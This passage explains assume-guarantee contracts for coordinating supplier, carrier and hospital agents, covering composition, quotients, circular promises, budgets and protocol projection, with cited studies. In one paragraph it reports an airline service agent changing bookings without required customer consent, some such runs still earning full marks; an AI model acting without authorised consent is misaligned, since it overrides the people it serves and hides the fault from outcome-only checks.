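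Take an order with t_o ≤ 12. The supplier must hand over a parcel of at most 20 kg by t_o + 4, which is hour 16 at the latest. The carrier's assumption (t_h ≤ 17 and w ≤ 20) therefore holds, and the carrier must deliver within six hours of handover:

t_d ≤ t_h + 6 ≤ (t_o + 4) + 6 = t_o + 10

The supplier guarantees nothing for an order with t_o > 12. It could hand over a 25 kg parcel, which would release the carrier from its guarantee too, so the combined assumption has to exclude such orders. Together, the two agents assume t_o ≤ 12 and guarantee t_d ≤ t_o + 10. An order placed at noon arrives by 10 p.m., as the hospital wanted.

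Suppose the carrier moves its cutoff from 17 to 15. The supplier may still hand over a noon order at hour 16. The carrier then has no deadline, and the dressings could arrive the next week without anyone breaching a contract. Preventing this requires t_o + 4 ≤ 15, so the order must arrive by 11. The guarantee is still t_d ≤ t_o + 10. The hospital's cutoff moves by only one hour because the old contracts left an hour between the latest handover and the carrier's cutoff.

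Conjunction would have hidden the problem because its assumption, A₁ ∪ A₂, admits the noon order. That order meets the supplier's assumption, but nobody would have to deliver to the hospital by any particular time. Conjunction therefore suits several requirements on one agent, while combining the contracts of different agents requires composition.

Two contracts are incompatible when their combined assumption, A, is empty. For example, if the supplier packs only in the afternoon and guarantees a handover between hours 16 and 18, no order time can meet a cutoff of 15. The parties should test for incompatibility after removing the internal variables. Before that step, A still contains runs in which the supplier breaks its guarantee by handing over early, and the hospital cannot cause those runs.

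Removing t_h and w lets the two companies keep their handover times private, but it also makes breaches harder to trace. If a noon order arrives at 11 p.m., the composed contract shows that there was a breach but not which company was responsible. *Composite Contract Enforcement in Hierarchical Component Systems* (Collet, Malenfant and colleagues, 2007) identifies this difficulty in applying Abadi and Lamport's theorem to software, since the contract of the whole depends on guarantees hidden inside it. The paper's framework records which component is responsible for what, so it can trace a violation of the composite contract. The hospital's partners would likewise have to keep their separate contracts on file with the composed one.

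### Why companies can work apart

Composition is useful to separate companies because of a theorem that Benveniste and colleagues call independent implementability. If C₁ and C₂ are compatible, and C₁′ ⪯ C₁ and C₂′ ⪯ C₂, then C₁′ and C₂′ are compatible too, and

C₁′ ∥ C₂′ ⪯ C₁ ∥ C₂

where ∥ stands for composition. The corresponding result for agents has a one-line proof. If M₁ and M₂ implement saturated contracts, then M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂, which is the guarantee of the composed contract.

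The hospital's own requirement is a contract that assumes t_o ≤ 12 and guarantees t_d ≤ 22. The original pair of contracts refines it, because t_o + 10 is at most 22 when t_o ≤ 12. Once someone has checked this, the supplier and the carrier can build, test and replace their agents without showing them to each other, because each checks its own agent against its own contract. If the supplier produces five versions of its agent and the carrier produces four, they need nine checks, whereas testing every pair of versions would take twenty and require both companies to share their agents.

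The theorem holds only for properties of single runs, so it does not cover secrets such as the outbreak.

Composition is also associative, so a fourth company can join and the parties can group the contracts as they like. The order matters when they mix composition with conjunction. If each company has timing and safety requirements, conjoining each company's requirements and then composing across companies gives a contract at least as strict as composing the timing requirements, composing the safety requirements and then conjoining the two results.

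### Pacti

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that can do these calculations. In it, a contract consists of an agent's inputs, its outputs, and two lists of linear inequalities, one for the assumptions and one for the guarantees. Only inputs may appear in the assumptions. The supplier's input is t_o, and its outputs, t_h and w, are the carrier's inputs.

When one agent's output is another's input, Pacti uses the first agent's guarantees to rewrite the second's assumptions in terms of outside inputs. For the delivery with the earlier cutoff, Pacti combines t_h ≤ 15 with t_h ≤ t_o + 4 to get t_o ≤ 11, then drops the supplier's own condition t_o ≤ 12 as redundant. An example by Incer and colleagues has the same form. One component assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i, the next assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o, and Pacti returns a contract that assumes i ≤ 1 and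 guarantees o′ ≤ i.

Pacti also merges contracts, checks refinement and computes the quotient, which is the contract a missing party would have to meet. If two contracts do not fit, it returns an error. In a case study on a genetic circuit, Incer and colleagues tried 13 sensors for one position, and Pacti reported that some sensors' guarantees did not meet the next part's assumptions. A hospital could screen suppliers in the same way.

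The 2023 version of Pacti accepts only linear inequalities, so it cannot express a rule about the order of messages or a single guarantee that offers a choice. To keep robots at least one cell apart, Incer and colleagues had to write four contracts for every pair. The bounds can also be pessimistic, because Pacti calculates them as if all the worst cases happen together. For a digital filter, it calculated a maximum error of 0.769, whereas trying every input gave 0.688. A hospital that relied on such bounds would never accept a pair of companies whose contracts were too weak, but it might reject a pair that would have served it well.

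Pacti does not check whether an agent keeps its contract or generate a monitor to do so. It also does not compose two agents if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs. This rules out the deadlocked supplier and carrier, because the supplier waits for the carrier before packing and the carrier waits for the supplier before booking a van.

### When each party waits for the other

Mutual dependence is common in trade. Suppose the hospital's contract is "I pay if you ship" and the supplier's is "I ship if you pay". If the hospital never pays and the supplier never ships, neither assumption holds, so both have kept their contracts.

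Together, the two saturated guarantees allow either both the goods and the money to arrive or neither. The supplier's guarantee meets the hospital's assumption and vice versa, but it is circular to conclude from this that both will arrive. The composition formula avoids this mistake because the composed assumption contains every run except the one in which nothing happens. An outside party, such as an escrow service that makes the hospital deposit the money first, therefore has to rule out that run.

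#### Safety properties

Circular promises do work if each depends only on the other party's past actions. Suppose the hospital's and the supplier's agents reply to each other automatically, and their principals want to prevent a flood of messages. Let x_n be the number of messages the hospital's agent sends in hour n, and y_n the number the supplier's agent sends.

- Hospital's agent: if y_k ≤ 10 in every hour k < n, then x_n ≤ 10.
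- Supplier's agent: if x_k ≤ 10 in every hour k < n, then y_n ≤ 10.

In hour 0 there are no earlier hours, so both agents must keep to the limit. If both have kept to it through hour n − 1, both must keep to it in hour n. By induction, neither ever exceeds it. If an agent does exceed the limit, every agent that did so in the first hour this happened was still under its obligation, so we can also tell who broke a contract.

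The one-hour gap is essential. If the hospital's agent promised x_n ≤ 10 on condition that y_n ≤ 10 in the same hour, and the supplier's agent promised the reverse, both could send 500 messages in hour 3. Neither would be in breach, because each would have violated the other's assumption.

Misra and Chandy introduced this way of reasoning about the safety of distributed systems in 1981. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces the use of induction over time back to them. The paper's tool, Timepiece, checks computer networks and makes time an explicit variable in every condition, so its users do not have to put the components in a fixed order to avoid circular reasoning. Contracts between companies can do the same by stating clock times.

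#### Liveness properties

The induction fails when the promises have no time limit, because there is no first moment of violation for it to rule out. Filippidis and Murray (2015), in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, use the example of Alice, who promises to do *a* at some later time whenever she sees *b*, and Bob, who promises to do *b* at some later time whenever he sees *a*. If both do nothing, both keep their promises forever. Even after Bob has done *b*, Alice is never late, because she may still do *a* later.

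Adding a deadline does not fix this. "I pay within a day of your shipping" is a safety property, but both parties can still keep such promises by doing nothing. One party must commit to acting first, unconditionally. If Bob must do b once, Alice must respond with a, Bob must then do b again, and so on. In the dressings example, the hospital could promise to pay by hour 10 regardless, and the supplier could promise to ship by hour 14 if it has been paid.

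Filippidis and Murray review other ways logicians have dealt with such circles. Pnueli allowed a proof to rely only on promises established at an earlier stage. Stark's rule covers sets of promises that contain no circle. McMillan permitted circles but required steps that take time. McMillan's method and an earlier one by Abadi and Lamport need a model of the components. This suits an engineer checking a finished design, but the hospital has no model of the carrier's agent. Filippidis and Murray instead use an algorithm to build the assumptions from the goals designers set for each component. They prove that, for some problems, circular dependence makes simple assumptions about what must keep happening insufficient, and they introduce assumptions that apply only under stated conditions.

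### Promises that bind each other

Often neither party wants to move first. The supplier fears that it will ship and never see the money, and the hospital fears the opposite. Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues (2013), in *Contract agreements via logic*, describe a logic for this case, which Bartoletti and Zunino had helped to develop in earlier work. It adds a new connective, contractual implication, written ↠. Let p mean "the hospital pays" and s "the supplier ships". With ordinary implication,

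(s → p) ∧ (p → s) does not entail p ∧ s,

but with contractual implication,

(s ↠ p) ∧ (p ↠ s) entails p ∧ s.

Under s → p, the hospital must pay once the supplier has shipped, whereas under s ↠ p, a matching promise to ship is enough. Two such promises bind both parties as soon as they are made, and neither may wait for the other to act first. *Contracts in distributed systems* (2011) uses separate notation for promises and facts, so that a program can derive what each party owes and compare it with what that party has done.

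The logic resolves a conflict between agreement and protection, both of which every party wants from a contract. Agreement means that each party has a strategy by which it either gets what it wants or can blame someone else for a breach. Protection means that a party has a strategy by which it cannot lose, whatever contract the other side brings. Bartoletti and colleagues recall an earlier result that the two cannot coexist in a broad class of contracts whose duties arise only after events. To be protected, a party must wait until its conditions have been met, and if every party waits, none of them can begin.

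Contractual implication lets a party act "on credit", before it has received anything. This is prudent if the other party must then honour the credit or be in breach. The supplier can safely ship first if the hospital's contract obliges it to pay, but not if the hospital may return a voucher instead, because the supplier could then be left with no claim to the money. Bartoletti and colleagues give an abstract version of this second case, in which a party can perform another action in place of the one promised.

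How well this protects an agent depends on the remedy for a breach. A supplier that ships on credit and receives nothing has "won" in the theory's sense, because it can blame the hospital, but the theory leaves compensation to an outside judge. The logic therefore creates an obligation for two hesitant agents, but the legal agreement has to provide compensation if one of them breaks it.

Companies that let a program combine their contracts must also guard against clauses written in bad faith. *Lending Petri nets and contracts* (2012) warns that carelessly composing a contract with an adversary's can easily lead to an attack. Its rules allow a contract to impose duties only on the parties it binds, and they forbid composing two contracts that bind the same party. Without such rules, a carrier could submit a contract with the clause "the hospital pays €500", and the program would treat this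 as the hospital's promise.

How hard it is to compute what follows from a set of promises depends on how complicated the promises are. For the full logic, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so no fast general method is known. Bartoletti and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for plain lists of facts and "if these things, then that" promises, a form that fits most terms of trade.

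### Contracts with temporal logic and degrees of success

Four numbers are enough to describe a contract for one delivery, but not a contract between agents that interact over weeks. Multi-agent systems researchers write assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, define a contract for any number of agents at once. Each agent's assumption must follow from the other agents' combined guarantees. These assumptions and guarantees may depend on each other in a circle, but all of them must be safety properties. The contract must also prevent any agent from violating its own assumption through its own actions, since that would release it from its duties. Companies would do well to copy this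 condition.

Their contracts also handle goals that the agents can only partly achieve. In one example, two vehicles carry goods to a building site and a third films it. Each vehicle's own goal counts for one sixth of the total score, and the shared goal of answering calls counts for one half. In constant bad weather with constant calls, the best possible score is 5/6. The agents can reach it if both carriers drive through the storms, which halves the score for each one's own goal, or if one carrier gives up its own goal entirely. The contract records which way of sharing the loss the agents accept. Dewes and Dimitrova treat the agents as cooperative, so the method does not determine which of two companies should bear the loss.

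Circular dependencies between agents also complicate composition in continuous time. Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that physically affect one another, such as robots. A weak form of contract satisfaction is enough to guarantee the behaviour of the whole system unless the influences form a circle, in which case each agent has to satisfy its contract in a stricter sense.

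*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) applies contracts to agents that learn by trial and error. Each contract contains a subtask, a diagram of its stages, a time limit and a required probability of success, and any agent that can meet it may take the job. In three benchmarks, with five training runs each, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation, and comparable methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long in the training loop. However, the agents all belonged to one team, and the theory requires each agent to have an idle mode in which it does not disturb the others. A carrier's agent that idles while still holding two booked bays at the hospital's dock would violate this condition.

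### Shared variables and bounded agents

Composition intersects sets of the same behaviours, so t_h has to mean the same thing in both contracts. Suppose the supplier again takes t_h to be when the order reaches the ramp, while the carrier takes it to be when the driver scans the order, up to three hours later. The composed guarantee can then be false even though it was calculated correctly. An order placed at hour 9 may reach the ramp at 13, be scanned at 16 and arrive at 22, although the composed contract promised delivery by 19. An order placed at noon may reach the ramp at 16 and be scanned at 19, after the carrier's cutoff of 17, so the carrier has no deadline for it.

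*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) describes a contract as a loop of conditional promises. The paper states that all parties must be able to understand the language of the promises, and calls language the bottleneck. Engineers have had the same problem with physical systems. Incer and colleagues quote a judgement that almost all failures in assembling systems occur at interfaces, mainly because specifications are incomplete, inconsistent or misunderstood.

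The algebra also applies only to agents whose behaviour someone can bound. The proof of independent implementation starts from M₁ ⊆ G₁, which means that every run the supplier's agent could produce satisfies its guarantee. Nobody can establish this for a language-model agent by listing its runs. Tests cannot establish it either, since, as Benveniste and colleagues note, they can disprove that a component implements its contract but cannot prove that it does.

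This affects whether the hospital can rely on the 11 o'clock deadline, but not how the deadline is calculated, which follows from the contracts alone. The supplier can bound part of its agent's behaviour with ordinary code, for example by letting the model choose only among packing slots that end within four hours of the order and parcels that weigh at most 20 kg. But code cannot ensure that a worker turns up to pack the box. The supplier will keep the promise t_h ≤ t_o + 4 on most days, but a contract whose guarantee is a fixed set of runs cannot express that.

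## Working out what a missing party must promise

Composition needs a contract from every party, but often one contract is not yet written. Suppose the hospital has kept its carrier and is looking for a new supplier. It knows when it needs the dressings and what the carrier promises, and must work out what to ask of the supplier. Engineers call this the missing component problem. Damera and colleagues trace it to 1983 work on communication protocols. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) gives its general form as A ∥ x ⪯ B, where A is the part that exists, B is the goal and x is the unknown. For agent contracts, the solution is the quotient.

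The hospital's evening shift restocks the wards at 8 p.m., so any order placed by noon must now arrive by hour 20. The carrier's contract is the same as before:

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's goal | t_o ≤ 12 | t_d ≤ 20 |
| Carrier's dispatch agent | t_h ≤ 17 and w ≤ 20 | t_d ≤ t_h + 6 |
| Supplier's sales agent | ? | ? |

### The quotient

Let (A, G) be the hospital's goal and (A_c, G_c) the carrier's contract, both in saturated form. In the closed form that Incer and colleagues give, the quotient has the assumption A_q and the guarantee G_q:

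A_q = A ∩ G_c

G_q = (G ∩ A_c) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G_c)

The supplier may assume that the hospital orders by noon (A) and that the carrier keeps its contract (G_c). It must ensure delivery by hour 20 (G) and the conditions that the carrier's contract assumes (A_c). The last term, ¬(A ∩ G_c), puts the contract in saturated form. The supplier has no obligations if the hospital orders late or the carrier breaks its contract.

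The limit w ≤ 20 in the supplier's contract comes from A_c, although the hospital's goal doesn't include weight. If the hospital had asked only for an early handover, a 25 kg parcel would have freed the carrier from its deadline without putting anyone in breach. Under the quotient, the supplier is in breach. It can't blame the carrier, which owes nothing for a 25 kg parcel and so still keeps its contract. Damera and colleagues call such conditions preservation obligations.

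The formula follows from the rule for composition. Let (A_x, G_x) be any saturated contract for the supplier. Composed with the carrier's contract, it refines the hospital's goal if and only if

G_x ∩ G_c ⊆ G and A ∩ G_x ∩ G_c ⊆ A_x ∩ A_c

By the first condition, the delivery must be on time whenever the supplier and the carrier both keep their contracts. By the second, if they both do so for an order placed by noon, both of their assumptions must hold. Solving for the supplier's half, and using the fact that both contracts are saturated, gives

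A ∩ G_c ⊆ A_x and G_x ⊆ (G ∩ A_c) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G_c)

These conditions state that the supplier's contract refines the quotient, so a contract is good enough if and only if it refines the quotient. The quotient is therefore the least demanding sound requirement, and a hospital that asks for it turns away no supplier whose contract would have been good enough.

### Removing what the supplier does not control

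The raw quotient makes the supplier answerable for t_d, which it cannot control because it does not drive the van. The supplier needs a contract about t_h and w, which it controls, given t_o, which it sees. Incer and colleagues built this conversion into Pacti. The program can replace a condition on variables outside a party's control with one at least as strict on variables the party controls or sees, because every refinement of the quotient is sound.

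Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, write the exact replacement as a statement about all values of the unwanted variable. For the dressings, it is:

for every t_d, if t_d ≤ t_h + 6, then t_d ≤ 20

This is true exactly when t_h ≤ 14. After a handover at hour 14, the carrier must deliver by hour 20. After a handover at hour 15, it could deliver at hour 21 without breaching its contract. The carrier's own cutoff, t_h ≤ 17, is now redundant, but its weight limit is not. The assumption about the carrier also drops out, because the carrier can keep its contract whatever the supplier hands over, so this assumption does not restrict anything the supplier sees. The result is:

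| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's sales agent | t_o ≤ 12 | t_h ≤ 14 and w ≤ 20 |

The earlier supplier's promise of a handover within four hours is too weak. The supplier could hand over a noon order at 4 p.m., and the dressings could then arrive at 10 p.m. A cautious hospital might instead ask for a handover within two hours of the order. That would be sound but needlessly strict, since the supplier would have to hand over an 8 a.m. order by 10 a.m., even though 2 p.m. would be early enough.

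The same calculation works for any missing party. If the hospital had kept the earlier supplier and needed a new carrier, then under the quotient the carrier could assume t_h ≤ 16 and w ≤ 20, and would have to deliver by hour 20.

The algebra does not model what a party can know when it acts. Suppose the carrier takes heavy parcels only on days when its van turns out not to be full. The quotient would allow heavy parcels on exactly those days, but the supplier packs before anyone knows which days they are, so it would have to keep every parcel light. Someone therefore has to check that an agent could follow the derived contract using only what it sees.

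For requirements over time, removing variables can also make the answer stricter than necessary. Narter and colleagues extended Pacti to contracts with conditions that hold at the start, at every moment, or again and again forever, such as "a van keeps returning to the dock". The exact answer sometimes cannot be written in this form, so their procedure returns a stricter one that can. In one of their examples, a component could meet the exact condition, but the procedure returns "false", which no component can satisfy. The calculation can also be slow. In tests with true-or-false variables, removing two took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took over ten minutes. With linear inequalities, like those for hours and kilograms, removing up to eight took less than a second.

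### A test with a warehouse robot

In October 2026, Damera and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested whether a derived contract helps a language model supply the missing part. The missing part was a simulated warehouse robot's local controller, which turns a planned path into speed and turning commands. The robot had to drive 12 m across open floor and stop at a dock within 90 seconds. It could not exceed 0.5 m/s and had to stay at least 0.40 m from a worker who crossed its path.

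The robot's other parts were already in place, and each assumed something about the controller. The perception system reported a person's position accurately only if the robot turned at no more than 0.8 radians per second while the person was in view. The localisation system, which estimates where the robot is, needed the robot to turn slowly before every stop, and the drive also had a turning limit. Even when the controller respected these limits, the perception system's report could be 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance to the person by 0.30 m.

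The controller receives only the reported distance, so the 0.40 m rule had to be translated into a condition on that distance. Adding up every possible error gave a minimum reported distance of 0.74 m plus allowances for how far the robot and the worker could have moved since the last report. This is the same step as replacing t_d ≤ 20 with t_h ≤ 14.

They gave the model one of three task statements:

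- The derived requirement came from the quotient. It included this margin and the turning limits, in formulas with explanations.
- The mission-only requirement covered the route, the speed, the dock and the 0.40 m, as if every report were exact and current. It left out the turning limits.
- The natural-language task described the whole goal in words, along with the other parts' tolerances and turning limits. The model had to work out the margin itself.

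The model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, first had to write a complete controller, then a smaller program called a governor, which corrects the commands of an existing route follower. It had six attempts at each, but none passed the tests for its task under any of the three statements, so the researchers let it choose from 384 ready-made governors.

The tests covered 482 simulated situations. Twelve governors passed under the derived requirement, and all of them kept the worker safe even when the other parts performed as badly as their contracts allowed. Of the 112 that passed under the mission-only requirement, 88 were unsafe in those conditions. The tests for that requirement used ideal stand-ins for the other parts, so they could not distinguish the safe governors from the unsafe ones.

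Given the derived requirement, the model chose one of the 12 safe governors. Its first choice under the mission-only requirement was also safe, but three of 20 further choices were unsafe. The researchers ran one of these three on the full simulated robot, along with the other choices and two controllers they had written themselves. They also searched for a hard setting, where the other parts worked close to their contractual limits, and scored two of the six controllers in it.

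| Controller | Safe at the other parts' limits? | Standard runs that met the goal | Hard runs that met the goal | Closest approach to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, derived requirement | Yes | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Model's first choice, mission-only | Yes | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.57 m |
| Model's later choice, mission-only | No | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Model's choice, natural language | Yes | 30 of 30 | one run, not counted | 1.22 m |
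| Hand-written reference | Yes | 30 of 30 | not run | 1.56 m |
| Hand-written to the letter of mission-only | No | 0 of 30 | not run | contact in 29 runs |

The unsafe choice passed all 30 standard runs, so ordinary testing would not have exposed it. In the hard setting, it came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, even though every other part met its contract.

Another hand-written controller for the missing part broke a neighbour's assumption. Before stopping, it turned too fast for the localisation system to handle. It passed every mission-only test but failed every test of the derived requirement. On the full robot, it stopped 0.26 m from the dock in all nine runs, while the robot reported that it had docked. Similarly, if a supplier handed over 25 kg parcels on time, its own records would also show success.

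The study supports telling the designer what the neighbours assume, but it does not show that formulas work better than careful prose. The natural-language task also included those assumptions, and the governor chosen under it was safe and met the goal in all 30 standard runs. The researchers recorded only one run of that governor in the hard setting, as an illustration, and left it out of their counts. In that run, it came no closer than 1.25 m to the worker. The evidence for the governor chosen under the derived requirement is also limited. If N independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N) with 95% confidence. This bound is 9.5% for 30 runs, but about 53% for the four hard runs. The counts of governors that passed each set of tests are stronger evidence.

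The study was done entirely in simulation with one fairly small model, which mostly picked from a menu. In a second task, the model wrote working code for part of the perception system, with the controller already in place. That code met the goal in all 30 runs, but only after a first run had exposed a fault that the tests did not cover. One team also wrote all the contracts and could look inside every part, whereas the hospital cannot look inside its carrier's agent.

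### Dividing one goal among several parties

If the hospital has neither a supplier nor a carrier, the quotient gives only what the two must achieve together, which is to deliver a noon order within eight hours. If the supplier takes up to s hours and the carrier up to c, any split with s + c ≤ 8 meets this requirement. The algebra does not determine whether packing gets three hours and driving five, or the reverse, so the parties have to agree on a split.

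Once each party has its own goal, the parties must still decide what each may assume about the others. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove that the resulting contracts guarantee the joint goal if and only if two conditions hold. First, no party may assume more about a neighbour than that neighbour's own goal guarantees. If the carrier assumes parcels of at most 20 kg, for example, the supplier's goal must include that limit. Second, the assumptions must not form a circle, where a party relies on another whose own promise depends, directly or through others, on the first. A delay, like the one-hour delay that made circular message limits safe, is another way to handle circular assumptions, but Kanno and colleagues note that it demands more of every agent's controller.

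Mergers can create circular dependencies. Suppose firm A relies on B, and C relies on D. If A merges with D, and B merges with C, each of the two new firms relies on the other. Kanno and colleagues show that regrouping cannot create a circular dependency if only one agent makes assumptions that a neighbour could violate, or if all such assumptions concern a single agent.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated ring of twelve agents, each with a pump that fills its own tank and partly fills the next agent's. Agent 1 could not guarantee its water levels when it had to allow for everything agent 12's pump could do. It succeeded once it could assume that agent 12 would keep to a narrower range, which was already part of agent 12's goal. When every agent planned alone, most of the twelve still failed. Two groups of six succeeded after up to 27 seconds of planning, and a single group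 of all twelve needed 162 seconds. They then drew smaller groups so that only agents with loose requirements had neighbours outside their group. All of these groups succeeded within about five seconds.

Members of a group had to share their models, goals and current states, which competing companies are unlikely to do. Companies also cannot redraw their borders to make planning easier. But they can still copy the last arrangement by giving more slack to the agents that deal with outsiders. For the hospital's order, this would mean leaving a spare half hour around the handover rather than inside the supplier's warehouse.

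### Dividing a budget

Some joint limits are simply totals, such as money, time or tokens, the units of text by which providers of language models charge. *Agent Contracts* opens with a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. The paper's conservation rule is that the agents' combined use of each resource r must not exceed its budget:

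Σ_j c_j^(r) ≤ B^(r)

Here c_j^(r) is what agent j has used and B^(r) is the total budget. The coordinator holds back a reserve of perhaps 10–15% and divides the rest equally, in proportion to the expected work, or according to the agents' requests, with a cap on each request. When an agent finishes, its unused share returns to the reserve. For example, if a hospital's booking program accepts 100 requests a day, the hospital could keep 10 in reserve and give three agents 45, 30 and 15. If the first agent finishes after using 35, its other 10 join the reserve, and the hospital can give out 20 more.

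*Agent Contracts* tests this on a team of three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The allocations never added up to more than the total budget of 100,000 tokens. However, one agent used 56,000 tokens against an allowance of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it, because a model's token use is known only after each call. The conservation result therefore covers only the tokens the coordinator allocated, and a single large call can still break the limit on actual use. Even a reserve of 15% of the total budget, or 15,000 tokens, would not have covered the 16,000-token overrun.

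In a second experiment, pairs of agents attempted 70 programming problems. With a token budget and at most three rounds of revision, they used 90% fewer tokens on average than with no budget and up to six rounds. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because both limits changed at once, the experiment does not show how much of the saving came from the budget.

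In all of these tests, one coordinator created the agents' contracts and could stop any of them. Companies would have to agree on who holds the pool and who decides the shares. They also have less reason to return what they don't use, because a carrier that gives back ten booking requests helps its rivals and may need those requests itself later that day.

### When neighbours do not state their assumptions

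The quotient protects the hospital only if the carrier has stated its true assumptions. Suppose the carrier's vans cannot take boxes taller than 60 cm, but its contract does not mention height. The supplier's derived contract then has no height limit either. The supplier hands over a 70 cm box, the driver leaves it behind, and the wards do not get their dressings. The carrier is in breach, because its promise to deliver did not depend on height. This gives the carrier a reason to state its assumptions.

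The carrier may also be tempted to declare stricter limits than it needs. If it can carry 20 kg but declares a limit of 10 kg, it will breach its contract less often, but the supplier will have to split heavy orders. The calculation won't reveal the unnecessary restriction, because the resulting contract is still sound. The hospital can reduce this problem by calculating the quotient for several carriers and comparing how much freedom each leaves the supplier.

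A company often does not know its own assumptions. Even Damera and colleagues, who controlled every part of their robot, had to change four of the limits in their contracts and repair one component after trial runs. They also prove that no number of tests with ideal stand-ins for the neighbours can find every fault of this kind. The hospital and its partners should therefore run trial orders with their real agents before they rely on a derived contract. These trials should include heavy parcels and handovers close to the cutoff.

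If the carrier does not want to reveal its exact delivery time, the hospital can use a safe upper bound instead. A promise of "at most eight hours" rather than six gives t_h ≤ 12. This is sound, but the carrier's secrecy then leaves the supplier no time to pack an order placed at noon. The exact figure would not stay secret for long anyway, since a supplier that knows the dressings are due by hour 20 and must hand them over by hour 14 can work out that the carrier takes up to six hours.

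The derived contract also has to change whenever a neighbour's contract does. In an early set of tests, Damera and colleagues doubled the permitted age of the perception system's reports from 0.40 to 0.80 seconds. The number of safe governors fell from 24 to 12, and the raw quotient still admitted exactly the safe ones. The version rewritten for what the controller can observe admitted 12 governors before the change and none after it. The hospital should recalculate the contract when the carrier changes its terms. If no supplier can meet the new contract, the hospital should check the raw quotient before concluding that the job is impossible.

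## Specifying who may say and do what, and when

The contracts so far limit four numbers, but two runs with the same numbers can differ in ways that matter. Suppose the supplier has run out of the brand the hospital ordered and sends a substitute. In one run, its agent asks the hospital first, and the hospital agrees. In another, the agent sends the substitute and asks afterwards. The order time, handover time, delivery time and weight are the same, so both runs satisfy every contract, but in the second run the hospital had no chance to refuse.

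Checking only the final result can miss actions taken without the required consent. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested a customer-service agent for an airline whose policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change to a booking. In one pass through the benchmark τ-bench, the agent made changes without a yes in 13 tasks. Eight of those tasks still earned full marks because the airline's database ended in the expected state.

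The parties therefore also need a protocol that settles who may send or do what, and when.

### Three agents that wait for each other

If each party sets its own rules about when to act, the order may never get under way. Suppose the three agents follow these rules:

| Agent | Waits for | Then sends |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's ordering agent | confirmation from the supplier | address to the carrier |
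| Supplier's sales agent | delivery slot from the carrier | confirmation to the hospital |
| Carrier's dispatch agent | address from the hospital | delivery slot to the supplier |

Each rule makes sense on its own. The hospital does not want to give out a storeroom's address before anyone has accepted the order. The supplier does not want to confirm a delivery it cannot arrange, and the carrier cannot plan a route without that address. Together, the rules leave all three waiting for one another, so nobody sends anything.

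Tests can easily miss this deadlock. If the hospital and the supplier test their agents with a stand-in carrier that offers a slot immediately, the order goes through. Under the agent contracts, the problem becomes visible only at hour 14, when the supplier misses its handover deadline. The supplier is then in breach, although changing any of the three rules would have prevented the failure.

### From one global description to three local programs

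Programmers can avoid such circles by writing the whole exchange as one text and deriving each party's part from it. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, designed a language for this and a program, ZipperGen, that runs the result. A text in this language contains messages, local actions, conditionals and loops, and every conditional or loop names the one party that decides it. For the dressings, the text could be:

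1. The hospital sends the order to the supplier.
2. The supplier decides whether it can fill the order from stock.
3. If it can, the hospital sends the address to the carrier, the carrier sends a slot to the supplier, and the supplier sends a confirmation to the hospital.
4. If it cannot, the supplier sends a refusal to the hospital.

The next step is projection, which turns the text into a separate program for each party. A message becomes a "send" for its sender, a "receive" for its receiver and nothing for anyone else. A local action stays only with the party that performs it. The order splits as follows:

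| Global step | Hospital | Supplier | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | send order | receive order | |
| Stock decision | receive decision | decide and tell both others | receive decision |
| In stock: address | send address | | receive address |
| In stock: slot | | receive slot | send slot |
| In stock: confirmation | receive confirmation | send confirmation | |
| Out of stock: refusal | receive refusal | send refusal | |

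The global text contained no messages announcing the supplier's stock decision. Projection adds them because otherwise the hospital would not know whether to send the address, and the carrier would not know whether to expect it. Bollig and colleagues give a simple case in which such announcements are unavoidable. One agent tosses a coin until it lands on tails, and a second agent must take one step per round. The second agent cannot see the coin and receives no other messages, so it can keep count only if the first announces each round.

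The announcements carry a reserved tag that ordinary messages cannot use, so nothing a language model writes in a message can pass for one. However, the carrier now learns from them whenever the supplier runs out of dressings, so the parties have to check the added messages against their confidentiality requirements.

Once every party knows which branch it is in, the three programs cannot deadlock, because some party can always act on the earliest unfinished step in the global text. Every party has finished its part of all the steps before that one. If the step's message has not been sent, its sender can send it without waiting for the receiver, because messages go into a queue. If the message is already in the queue, it is the next one due, and the receiver can take it. In the order for dressings, the hospital now sends the address before it waits for the confirmation, which removes the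 circular wait.

The full proof is harder because some agents may start a later part of the text before others have finished an earlier one. Bollig and colleagues proved that the earlier part can always be completed, and they checked all their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Projection also fixes the order in which an agent takes messages from its queues. In one of their examples, a planning agent sends its plan to a human reviewer and to an agent that carries it out. A fourth agent needs both the reviewer's critique and the result. The result may arrive first, and an agent that took messages in order of arrival would then take the wrong one, so the program derived by projection waits for the critique.

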